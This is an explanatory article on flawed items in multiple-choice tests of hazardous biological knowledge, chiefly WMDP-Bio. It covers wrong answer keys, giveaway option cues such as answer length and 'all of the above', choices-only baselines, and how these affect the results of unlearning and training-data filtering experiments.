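# Item flaws, wrong answer keys and option-only shortcuts in multiple-choice tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge

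## How hazard-proxy questions are written and how they can fail

Developers of large language models and governments want to know whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A multiple-choice test is one common way to find out. Asking about the dangerous knowledge directly would mean writing down the dangerous answers, so researchers use a hazard-proxy test, which asks about knowledge that is close to dangerous but short of it, and they estimate the model's dangerous knowledge from the score. Flawed questions make this estimate less accurate. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a test-taker can get others right by looking only at the options.

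A prominent public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a standard test that anyone can run on a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its 1,273 biology questions are called WMDP-Bio.

### Why ask about neighbouring subjects

When WMDP appeared, AI companies kept most of their tests for weapons-related knowledge private, and each test covered only a few specific routes to harm. Outside researchers could not build on them. Publishing truly hazardous questions and answers would have solved that problem, but attackers could have read them too, which would have been worse. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions on knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous knowledge they wanted to measure. For example, research that makes existing pathogens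 more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. In chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, the writers stayed close to very sensitive material without including it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* explains that before writing questions, the experts wrote threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. The biological threat model begins with the idea for an attack, goes through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. The chemical one goes from buying materials through synthesis, purification and transport to use. The questions cover these stages unevenly, partly because the writers chose to add nothing on releasing potential pandemic pathogens beyond what questions on the history of bioweapons already contained. Of the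 408 chemistry questions, 127 concern general knowledge of the materials and only 19 concern purification, so a single chemistry score averages over an uneven mix of topics.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question revealed sensitive information, and lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The work cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

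Li and colleagues made one attempt to test whether knowledge of the neighbouring subject tracks knowledge of the dangerous one. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after "unlearning", a further round of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The result is encouraging, but it would look the same if both sets shared a defect. The private questions came from the same writing process, so any habit of the writers that helped a model guess would have helped it on both sets.

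### 4,157 questions or 3,668

Sources give two figures for the size of WMDP, each correct for its release. The launch post, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions, with 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. On 23 April 2024 the project replaced that set with one of 3,668 questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The revised paper and Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in a UK government library of model tests, both use the smaller figure. Biology scores from March 2024 and that summer therefore come from different tests. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% in the first version of the paper and 63.7% in the revision.

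The update notes on the project's code page, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, list the reasons for the change. Some cybersecurity questions were too long to run conveniently. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out that some biology questions had too little potential for misuse to belong in the set. The project also fixed formatting and character encoding errors. The notes don't mention wrong answers or giveaway options as reasons, so the April revision should not be mistaken for an item audit, a systematic check of questions for wrong keys, ambiguity or giveaway cues.

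### What the authors read into a score

Each WMDP question has four options, one of which is correct. In the standard set-up, the model receives the question with the options labelled A to D, and the evaluator takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model cannot abstain, so blind guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They add that a model may simply have memorised facts, since many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data, and that the test does not show whether a model would pass on its knowledge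 in a helpful form. They suggest that a score above some threshold could trigger a fuller evaluation, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

These sensible cautions concern the inference from knowledge to danger, whereas item flaws affect the earlier inference from score to knowledge. Those flaws begin to matter when scores are near chance, as in the paper's unlearning results. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2% after unlearning, which the paper describes as near random. But on 1,273 questions, a blind guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273), or about 1.2 percentage points, so 31.2% is about five standard deviations above the 25% expected by chance. The model may have retained a little knowledge, or the options may give away some answers to a model that has none, and the score alone cannot distinguish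 these explanations.

### The parts of an item

Professional examiners have a settled vocabulary for all this. Much of it appears in Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues (2021), *Constructing Written Test Questions for the Health Sciences*, the item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States. An item is one test question together with its options and its marked answer. Here is an invented one:

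> Which gas do yeast cells release that makes bread dough rise?
>
> A. Oxygen
> B. Carbon dioxide
> C. Nitrogen
> D. Hydrogen

The question text is called the stem, the option the writer marks as correct (here B) is the key, and the other three options are distractors. A distractor need not be wholly false. In a diagnosis question, for example, several illnesses may be possible but one most likely. Such an item works as long as experts can rank the options on a single scale and agree on the top one. Billings and colleagues also recommend checking an item by covering its options, because a well-prepared test-taker should usually be able to answer from the stem alone, as is possible with the yeast item.

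Chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, but few test-takers guess blindly. On this item, anyone who can rule out hydrogen as implausible has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, and anyone who can rule out two distractors has a one-in-two chance. Some of this ability comes from partial knowledge of the subject, and some comes from test-wiseness, which is skill at using the form of a test rather than its subject matter to gain marks.

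### Five ways to spoil the item

The examiners' guide sorts technical flaws into those that add irrelevant difficulty and those that give cues to the test-wise. A similar division works for hazard-proxy tests if errors in the answer are added to the first group. The first four rows below cover flaws that can make a knowledgeable test-taker lose the mark, and the last covers those that let test-takers gain marks without the knowledge being tested.

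| Flaw | Stem | Options, with the key in bold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Which gas do yeast cells release that makes bread dough rise? | **Oxygen**; carbon dioxide; nitrogen; hydrogen |
| Two defensible answers | Which substance do yeast cells release as they ferment the sugar in bread dough? | Oxygen; **carbon dioxide**; ethanol; hydrogen |
| No correct answer | Which gas do yeast cells release that makes bread dough rise? | Oxygen; **carbon monoxide**; nitrogen; hydrogen |
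| Unclear stem | Which gas is associated with bread dough? | Oxygen; **carbon dioxide**; nitrogen; hydrogen |
| Giveaway options | Which gas do yeast cells release that makes bread dough rise? | Oxygen; **carbon dioxide, which the dough then traps as small bubbles**; nitrogen; hydrogen |

A wrong key marks an incorrect option as the answer. A test-taker who knows about yeast then loses the mark, one who mistakenly believes the answer is oxygen gains it, and a blind guesser still has one chance in four. The key is also wrong when no option is correct, but then someone has to rewrite the options, because moving the key to another one will not help. A one-word slip, such as "monoxide" for "dioxide", is enough to leave an item without a correct option.

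When a question has two defensible answers, a well-informed test-taker has to guess which one the writer had in mind. For example, a writer might reword a question about rising dough to ask what fermenting yeast releases, without noticing that the new stem no longer mentions dough. The writer is still thinking of carbon dioxide, but yeast also releases ethanol.

Unclear stems can also have this effect. If a question asks which gas "is associated with" bread dough, the answer could be carbon dioxide, nitrogen, which is the main component of the air that kneading folds in, or oxygen, which the yeast uses up early on. Billings and colleagues warn against this phrase. In one of their examples, a question about a heart defect in children, the test-taker has to assume the child's age, the severity of the defect and whether anyone has treated it. Even experts give different answers when they make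 different assumptions.

In the last row, the key's length gives it away. Writers tend to take more care over the statement that has to be true, so someone who has never heard of yeast may well pick the one option that comes with an explanation. An option-only shortcut is a cue in the options that reveals the key to someone who could not answer the question. The usual way to look for shortcuts is to hide the stem, show a model the options and record how often it picks the key. Its accuracy is the choices-only baseline.

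Item writers can easily give away the answer without noticing. In the original yeast item, carbon dioxide is the only compound and the only two-word option, while the other three options are elements, so choosing the odd one out gets the mark. Changing the options to carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide makes them more alike but adds a new cue. The key is now the only option that shares a word with each of the others, which a test-wise reader will also notice. Using carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and nitrogen monoxide would remove both cues, although carbon dioxide would still be the most familiar name.

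Real repairs go wrong in much the same way. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws, including breaches of 19 item-writing rules from education research. One of the revised benchmarks it examined, MMLU-Pro, adds distractors written by a language model to an older general-knowledge test to make it harder. Accuracy fell, but some of the new distractors were implausible and others were correct answers.

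They also caution that a right answer without the stem does not always come from a shortcut. In their example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question was probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

### What a two-expert check can catch

WMDP requires two experts from different organisations to check each question, which is stricter than much of the field's practice. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

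Such a check should be good at finding wrong keys and items with no correct answer, provided the checker works out an answer before looking at the key. A checker who sees the key first only has to find it plausible, which is a much weaker test. The rule as Li and colleagues state it specifies how many people look at an item and where they work, but not whether they answer before seeing the key. Drawing the two people from different organisations probably helps most with second defensible answers, because a specialist with different training is more likely to argue for ethanol. Unclear stems are harder to catch, because two virologists may fill a gap in the wording with the same assumption without noticing the gap.

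Even people looking for flaws do not always agree on them. Balepur and colleagues had two researchers with experience of multiple-choice testing label the same samples of items, using definitions, and reported agreement above 80%. That is respectable, but at that rate reviewers could still disagree about a fair number of items in a set of 1,273.

Some problems in WMDP got past the experts. The biology set shrank by 247 questions, about one in six, after outsiders objected that some of them had little to do with misuse. Other faults may have entered after the experts had finished. Three days after the paper appeared, the Center for AI Safety corrected the way the cybersecurity set shuffled its options, again after an outsider reported the problem, and it corrected the encoding faults in April. Losing a minus sign or Greek letter can make a correct key wrong without the knowledge of anyone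 who approved the original text.

Option-only shortcuts are the flaw this kind of review is least likely to catch. A reviewer reads the stem, recalls the answer, sees that it matches the key and approves the item. These steps are sound, but they don't test whether the options alone give the key away. Experts also find it hard to judge this because the right answer is already obvious to them. And some cues are barely present in a single item. It means little if one key is longer than its distractors, but if keys tend to be longer across a thousand items, any model that picks up on the pattern will score higher. That pattern is visible only when someone compares lengths across the whole set, as researchers later did for WMDP-Bio.

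## Answer length and "all of the above" as cues in WMDP-Bio

Always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio, without reading the questions, would score 42% by one count and 46% by another, which is higher than the 31.2% Zephyr-7B scored after unlearning. Students have long used such rules in exams, and education researchers have catalogued them and measured how much they help.

### Cues that test-wise students look for

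The cues in the table come mostly from the item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and from *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016), a check of a year's exams at a veterinary school. The example items are invented.

| Cue | Item, with the key in bold | What a test-wise reader does |
|---|---|---|
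| Longest option | Why do bakers put salt in bread dough? To colour it; to dry it; **to add flavour and, in moderate amounts, to slow the yeast**; to sweeten it | Picks the most detailed option |
| Odd one out | Where did people first grow potatoes? France; Germany; Poland; **the Andes** | Picks the only option that is not a European country |
| Convergence | Bean seeds sprout best in soil that is: **warm and moist**; warm and dry; cold and moist; hot and salty | Notices that "warm" and "moist" each appear twice and picks the option with both |
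| Absolute terms | Tomato plants: always need a greenhouse; never need feeding; **may need support as they grow**; only fruit in deep shade | Rules out "always", "never" and "only" |
| Grammar | The main pollinator of apple blossom is a: **bee**; ant; earwig; aphid | Rules out the three that need "an" |
| Repeated word | Which tool is best for pruning roses? Trowel; rake; **pruning shears**; dibber | Matches "pruning" to "pruning" |
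| Exhaustive options | When water freezes, it: **expands**; contracts; keeps the same volume; turns blue | Sees that the first three cover every possibility and rules out the fourth |
| "All of the above" | Which of these is a citrus fruit? Lemon; lime; grapefruit; **all of the above** | Recognises two and ignores the third |

The odd-one-out and convergence rules lead to opposite choices, so the test-taker has to guess how the writer made the distractors. According to the NBME guide, convergence appears when a writer starts from the key and changes parts of it to make distractors. Unlike the other cues, the grammar and repeated-word cues require the stem, so a choices-only baseline will miss them.

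Test-wiseness is a measurable and learnable skill. Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, built a 24-item test of six cues, including option length and convergence. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged about 65%, and students who were taught test-taking improved significantly.

The gain from any one cue in a real exam may be modest. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, gave 263 medical students a mock exam in which each item had a flawed and an unflawed version, and each student saw only one of the two. Making the correct answer the longest option raised the average score on those items from 61.9% to 66.2%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of ten comparisons. "None of the above" and "all of the above", which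 they tested together, had no significant effect. But these students already knew most of the answers, and a cue can only help on questions that a test-taker would otherwise get wrong, so a model that knows very little has more to gain.

### From 25% to 50% by elimination

Several of these cues only remove distractors, but that is enough to move a score a long way. As with the yeast item, ruling out two of four options raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. If a test-taker can do this on a share *f* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is

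0.5*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) = 0.25 + 0.25*f*.

Doing it on half of WMDP-Bio would give 37.5%, or about 477 correct answers where blind guessing gives 318.

The same score can therefore come from very different states of knowledge. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, answered 560 of 1,273 questions correctly (44.0%). A test-taker could get about the same score by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest blindly, or by knowing none of them but ruling out two distractors on three-quarters of the items and guessing among the remaining options.

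Rush and colleagues found a similar pattern in real exams, where students correctly answered 95% of items with an implausible distractor, against 80% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because good distractors are harder to write for easy questions.

### Two counts of the longest option

Farrell and colleagues report in an appendix that the longest answer is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied what models fail to learn when dual-use biology is filtered out of their training text. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and then screened the questions with other models. If length were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be about 25%. Even 42% is some 14 standard deviations above that.

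The four-point gap between the two counts amounts to about 50 items. Both teams used the 1,273-question set, and the same rule applied to the same text always gives the same count, so they must have counted differently or worked from slightly different copies of the text. Neither team explains how it measured length or handled ties. The unit matters because "a hot dry day" is longer than "photosynthesis" in words but shorter in characters. Farrell and colleagues may also have counted only keys that were longer than every distractor, while O'Brien and colleagues may have given credit for some keys that tied for longest. This explanation is plausible if they counted words, but less so if they counted characters, because long options rarely have exactly the same number of characters. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, states that the key must have more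 characters than any other option to count as longest.

WMDP-Bio is not unusual in this respect. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the key was initially the single longest option in over 55% of questions. Rush and colleagues report a lower figure, 20.6% of 1,682 items, but it isn't comparable with the WMDP-Bio figures because two raters judged whether a long key was a flaw. By length alone, the key would be the longest option about a quarter of the time even in a perfectly balanced set.

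A rule that scores 42% comes within two points of gemma-2b-it, but this doesn't mean that the model follows the rule, since the two could be right on different questions. Other research provides some evidence that models do use length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models that read both images and text favoured longer options when the differences between options were subtle. When one of these models was tested on 200 bird-identification items in which the correct option was the shorter one, a preference for the long wrong option emerged in its middle layers. Identifying birds from pictures is very different from answering virology questions, so these results make it likely, but don't demonstrate, that models also favour longer options on WMDP-Bio.

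### "All of the above"

"All of the above" is easy to exploit with partial knowledge. A student who recognises two of the statements as true can choose it without knowing anything about the third, and one who recognises a statement as false can reject it. Rush and colleagues also repeat a claim that it is correct 52% of the time on standardised exams, but their source is a popular book about outguessing people.

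Farrell and colleagues found that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct in WMDP-Bio. They give no count, so it is unclear how much choosing these options would raise a score on the whole set. O'Brien and colleagues reprint an exception, an item in which "Both A and C" is a distractor.

Gemma-2b-it tended to choose these options whatever the others were. It even chose "All of the above" when shuffling had put that option first, with nothing above it. The phrase makes no sense in that position, so the model was probably responding to the words themselves.

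### What the 24-order test measured

Farrell and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge from gemma-2b-it, so they first had to be reasonably sure that the model had it. They asked each of the 1,273 questions with its four options in all 24 possible orders, and kept only the 172 questions (13.5%) that the model answered correctly every time. This filter is good at removing questions that the model gets right only because it favors a particular letter, since a model that always answers A is right in exactly 6 of the 24 orders.

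The filter does not remove cues that move with the option, such as being the longest. "All of the above" makes literal sense only in last place, which it occupies in 6 of the 24 orders. To pass the filter on an item where it is the correct answer, a model must also choose it in the 18 orders where the wording does not fit. A model that simply favours the phrase would therefore pass, even though a careful reader might well fail.

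The researchers then gave the model the same 172 questions without their stems. It still chose the key in all 24 orders on 39 questions (23%), and in at least 20 of the 24 orders on 72 questions (42%).

The 23% is a share of 172 preselected questions, all of which the model had answered correctly in every order with the stem. Farrell and colleagues do not report how it did without the stem on the other 1,101. The figure is therefore not a choices-only baseline, which would cover the whole benchmark and count one answer per item. Nor is it reassuring that the figure is below 25%, the chance level for such a baseline, because picking letters at random would almost never hit the key 24 times in a row.

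It also does not follow that 39 items are flawed. Without a stem, a model may arbitrarily choose the same option in every order, and sometimes that option will be the key. Those items were also more likely to pass the first filter, because the same bias would have helped there. Farrell and colleagues do not report how often the model chose the same wrong option in every order across the full set, which would be a useful comparison. Their result does weaken the filter as a test of knowledge. The model had a perfect record on those 39 questions without the stem, so its perfect record with the stem is poor evidence of knowledge.

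### A hint from 28 cybersecurity questions

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found the length cue while trying to explain a disappointing result on WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's cybersecurity questions. They had unlearned facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the model on different facts from the same field to test how well the unlearning held. Accuracy rose again on some questions, and they suspected that the model was guessing some of these answers.

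The key was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions that recovered (52%) and 1 of the 7 that did not (14%). If length had no bearing on recovery, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. The researchers found the pattern after the fact, by asking a Claude model to look for regularities in the same questions and then checking its suggestion that the keys were often the most detailed options. They had already dropped every question with an answer of 60 characters or more, so this sample provides little evidence about the longest keys in the benchmark. The idea that retraining restores a model's ability to guess is reasonable, but 28 questions are too few to establish it.

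### Why experts write longer keys

Even careful writers can make the correct answer longer than the others. A true statement about biology often holds only under certain conditions, and an expert who leaves them out risks having a colleague dispute the answer key. False statements don't need these qualifications, so they can be shorter. For a question about why bread goes stale, a baker might write "mainly because its starch recrystallises, which happens faster in a fridge than at room temperature" as the correct answer and "because the yeast dies" as a distractor.

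Rush and colleagues attribute long keys to this wish for an indisputable answer, and note that both experienced and novice writers produce them. The NBME guide adds that writers probably compose the key first, and that many are teachers who like to include caveats and explanations. Expert review could make the problem worse, because a reviewer who finds a key too sweeping will ask for a qualification but has little reason to ask for one in a distractor. WMDP's two-expert check may have lengthened some keys in this way. "All of the above" is attractive for a simpler reason, since a writer with three true facts does not have to invent any distractors.

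Test writers can reduce these cues, but the repairs need care. NCCPA (2021), the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, recommends moving some of the key's detail into the stem. The geoscience team instead lengthened 136 distractors, which reduced the share of items whose key was the longest option from over 55% to 43.2%, about the same as in the unrepaired WMDP-Bio. The team had also found that "always" appeared 49 times, only in distractors, and replaced it with words such as "invariably". A search for "always" no longer finds these distractors, but a reader who distrusts absolute statements can still rule them out.

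*MedQA-MM* used a language model to lengthen one or two distractors until at least one was clearly longer than the key, with instructions to leave an item unchanged if no edit was safe. The same caution would apply in a hazard-proxy test, because added detail can turn a distractor into a second correct answer. Editing every item this way would also create a new cue, because the longest option would never be correct. A test-taker who noticed could rule it out and guess among the other three.

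## Screening WMDP-Bio with models that see only the options

O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing choices-only baseline for WMDP-Bio by hiding the stems of all 1,273 items and having three open models pick an answer from the options. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67% and its Llama 4 Scout 51.38%, while OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 50.12%. All three scored about twice the chance level and beat the 44.0% that the much smaller gemma-2b-it reached with the stems. They also beat the rule of always choosing the longest option, which the same team found scores 46%, so length alone cannot explain their scores.

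Models can score even higher without the question on some other benchmarks; *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites accuracy of up to 70% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But a hazard-proxy test is supposed to show whether a model lacks certain knowledge, and an option-only baseline near 50% makes that hard.

O'Brien and colleagues classed an item as open to shortcuts if all three models answered it correctly. They removed the 405 items (31.81%) that met this criterion and named the remaining 868 items WMDP-Bio Robust. They also released a copy of the benchmark that labels each item by topic and by whether it probably contains a shortcut, so others can repeat the split without running the models again.

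Requiring all three models to be right is a cautious rule. If two had been enough, the screen could have removed up to 386 more items, though the actual number can't be determined from the published accuracies. BenchMarker, the tool that Balepur and colleagues built, uses the majority of three models, but it also has the models guess the missing question and reports a shortcut only if that guess is wrong. The WMDP-Bio screen has no such step, so an item can be among the 405 because the models worked out what the question was.

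### Ruling out memorised questions

A model trained on text containing the benchmark may have memorized the keyed answers, and could then pick them without seeing the stem even if the options had no flaws. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 to limit this contamination. Its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, and WMDP became public in March 2024.

Llama 4 Scout lacks that protection. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, and the technical overview *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) both give a cutoff of August 2024. The unanimity rule makes up for much of this, because even if Scout had memorised an item, the item stayed in the set unless Llama 3.3 also picked the key. Llama 3.3 also had the highest score of the three, which would be odd if memorised questions were the main reason for the high baseline.

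The cutoff doesn't rule out earlier exposure to relevant text, because developers may fine-tune a model on text newer than its stated cutoff. More importantly, Llama 3.3 could have been trained on the open-access papers behind many of the questions. It may then pick an option because it matches a paper's main finding. The screen counts this as a shortcut, even though it is knowledge of biology.

### How many of the 405 could be luck

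Three models guessing blindly and independently would all be right on (1/4)³ of the items, or about 20. If they had kept their measured accuracies but succeeded independently of one another, the expected number would be

0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273 ≈ 179.

If the models' correct answers overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 638, the number of items OLMo 2 got right. The actual figure, 405, is more than twice what would be expected if their successes were independent, so the models tended to succeed on the same items. Some items must be much easier than others to answer from the options.

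The figure of 20 probably understates the role of luck, because models don't guess independently. These three learned from overlapping web text, and two have the same developer, so they are likely to share some arbitrary preferences. If their preferences were identical and they had no useful cues, all three would be right on a quarter of the items, or 318, but each would score only 25%, and these models scored higher. Weaker shared preferences could still have put some sound items among the 405.

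Subtracting 405 from each model's total gives its score on the items that stayed.

| Model, without the stems | Correct on all 1,273 | Correct on the remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 696 (54.67%) | 291 (33.5%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 654 (51.38%) | 249 (28.7%) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 638 (50.12%) | 233 (26.8%) |

The models' average accuracy on the 868 items is about 30%. If the models' successes had been independent, removing 179 items would have left an average of 44%, so the screen removed a large part of what these models could answer from the options alone.

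The screen itself lowers the models' average on the remaining 868 items, because it removed only items that all three models got right. The same screen would lower the average of three blind guessers from 25% to 23.8%. The real models average 30%, about six points above that, which suggests that the 868 items still contain some usable cues or recognisable answers.

A fourth model that played no part in the selection would give a fairer estimate, and it would probably score above 30%. An item with a strong cue stays in the set if just one of the three models happened to miss it, and a new model might get it right. Training a model on the options would probably uncover more cues. *Answer Matching* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with just the options, and did better after training on options alone. O'Brien and colleagues prompted their three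 models without training them for the task, so they tested the "robust" items only against those models and that method.

### The experiment behind the screen

O'Brien and colleagues needed a cleaner test for their experiment on filtering hazardous biology out of training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from general web pages, and the last 50 billion contained more science and more examples of questions and instructions.

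The researchers trained one model on all the documents. For the filtered models, they had Llama 3.3 extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from the collection of papers that accompanies WMDP, which includes papers the question writers used. They flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier and discarded only those the classifier also rejected, which removed 4.96% of documents.

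The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training. According to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's documentation for the unfiltered model, the whole family had the same training set-up apart from the filtering, so it is reasonable to attribute large differences in score to the filters.

All of the scores below are from tests with the stems restored.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | Weakly filtered model |
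|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 robust | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

The strongly filtered model's reported overall score of 39.91% doesn't match its two partial scores. Those correspond to 199 and 301 correct answers, for a total of 500, or 39.3%, whereas 39.91% would require 508. The other two models' figures are consistent. The version that O'Brien and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the same mismatch. The scores may come from different runs. Elsewhere the team reports 35.37% for this model on the robust questions, which is six more correct answers and would account for all but two of the missing eight. The unfiltered model's robust score also varies, from 42.97% to 43.55%. A difference of eight questions is too small to affect any of the comparisons below.

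### The filters lowered both scores

The strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, lowered the model's accuracy by 24 percentage points on the 405 questions and by fewer than 9 on the robust ones. If the 405 questions could be answered purely from the form of their options, the filter should have made little difference to the model's accuracy on them.

The unfiltered model's accuracy differed greatly between the two groups of questions, so it is fairer to compare margins above chance (25%). On the shortcut questions, the margin was 48.3 points for the unfiltered model and 24.1 for the strongly filtered one. On the robust questions, the margins were 18.2 and 9.7. Strong filtering removed about half of the margin on both. The estimate for the robust questions is imprecise, because with a margin this small on 868 questions, the share that remained could plausibly be anywhere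 from a third to nearly three-quarters. Still, accuracy on the shortcut questions clearly depends on what a model has read about biology.

This puts a rough limit on how much of the score can come from length, wording and other features that can be used without knowing the subject. If the strongly filtered model exploited these features as well as the unfiltered one did, they can account for at most the 24 points that the filtered model kept, or half of the unfiltered model's margin on these questions. The other half depended on the text that filtering removed.

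There is some evidence that the filtered models had not simply become worse at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed just under ten. The researchers concluded that the filtered model's lower score was most likely due to a real lack of knowledge. This check covers only the robust questions. Some cues in the shortcut questions may also take a little biology to notice. For example, spotting the odd one out among four proteins requires some knowledge of proteins, even though it is in one sense a matter of form.

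The weak filter had a less even effect, removing about a third of the margin on the shortcut questions and half of it on the robust ones. The last phase of the weakly filtered model's training included documents that mentioned blocked terms but that the classifier passed, and many of these were probably ordinary science. The model got 31 more shortcut questions right than the strongly filtered model did, but 7 fewer robust ones. One explanation is that general biology is often enough to answer a shortcut question, while the robust questions need more specialised facts. But each set of scores comes from only one model, and the difference on the shortcut questions is a little over two standard errors, so this is weak evidence at best.

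### Are the removed questions simply easier?

O'Brien and colleagues take the wide gap between shortcut and robust scores as confirmation that exploitable patterns are common in WMDP-Bio. The trouble is that easy questions would produce the same gap. Consider two invented items:

> What does yeast do in bread dough?
>
> A. It takes in sunlight to make starch
> B. It turns sugar into carbon dioxide and alcohol
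> C. It turns salt into sugar
> D. It turns flour into protein

> How many chromosomes does a haploid cell of baker's yeast have?
>
> A. 12
> B. 14
> C. 16
> D. 18

Anyone who knows a little about yeast can answer the first item (B) with the stem covered, because only one option states a familiar fact. The second item (C) is hard even with the stem and can't be answered without it. A choices-only screen would remove the first and keep the second, although neither item's options are badly written. Whether being able to answer the first item this way counts as a flaw is disputed, but removing items that test well-known facts makes the test harder.

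O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models of roughly similar size, which scored between 79.5% and 89.1% on the shortcut questions and between 52.4% and 64.6% on the robust ones. Each model's gap was between 24 and 32 points, compared with 30 for the unfiltered model. These results could reflect either easier questions or giveaway options, since both would help every model.

The smaller models' errors on the 405 are a more useful clue. By definition, all three screening models answered these items correctly without the stems. Even with the stems, the six open models missed between 11% and 20% of them, and the unfiltered model missed 27%. If the cues were as crude as "choose the long one", a model that could read the whole item should have had little trouble. This favours the view that many of the 405 require knowledge or reasoning that larger models have more of. The evidence isn't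 conclusive because, as *Answer Matching* points out, a model that could exploit a shortcut does not necessarily do so when it can also read the question.

A better test would be to run the filtered and unfiltered models on the 405 questions without the stems. If both did equally well, they would be using cues that require no biology, whereas a large gap would mean that even their correct choices-only answers depended on what was in their training data. Another test would be to rewrite the distractors to match the key in length and style, leave the stem unchanged, and measure how far scores fall, since a question that is easy for other reasons would stay easy.

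Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that the 405 questions are a mixture. Some must be there because of cues in their form, such as long keys, which WMDP-Bio certainly has. Many others are probably there because their keys are recognisable facts. So it would be a mistake to call 43.20% the unfiltered model's true score and the other 9.6 points inflation, because the model earned some of those points by knowing the material.

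The filter also appears more effective on the full benchmark, where it lowers accuracy by 13.5 points, than on the robust set, where it lowers accuracy by 8.5. Going by the partial scores, strong filtering reduced the model's correct answers by 172, and 98 of those were on shortcut questions. Dropping the 405 shortcut questions makes a model less likely to get credit for test-wiseness, but it also discards more than half of the measured effect of removing the biology.

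### Why filtered models still beat chance

The strongly filtered model scored 34.68% on the robust questions, more than six standard deviations above the 25% expected from guessing. Possible reasons are that the screen missed some cues or that the filter left in some of the relevant knowledge.

*SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, examined how well the WMDP questions match the papers supplied with them, the same collection from which O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist. It searched the collection for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one word turned up for 92.9% of the biology questions, but on closer inspection many of the matches were accidental, and the paper concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the collection. Matching single words is too crude to give a reliable count of such questions, but the conclusion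 is plausible. A fact about a virus can appear in a textbook chapter or news story that uses fewer than two blocked terms, and the filter would have let that text through.

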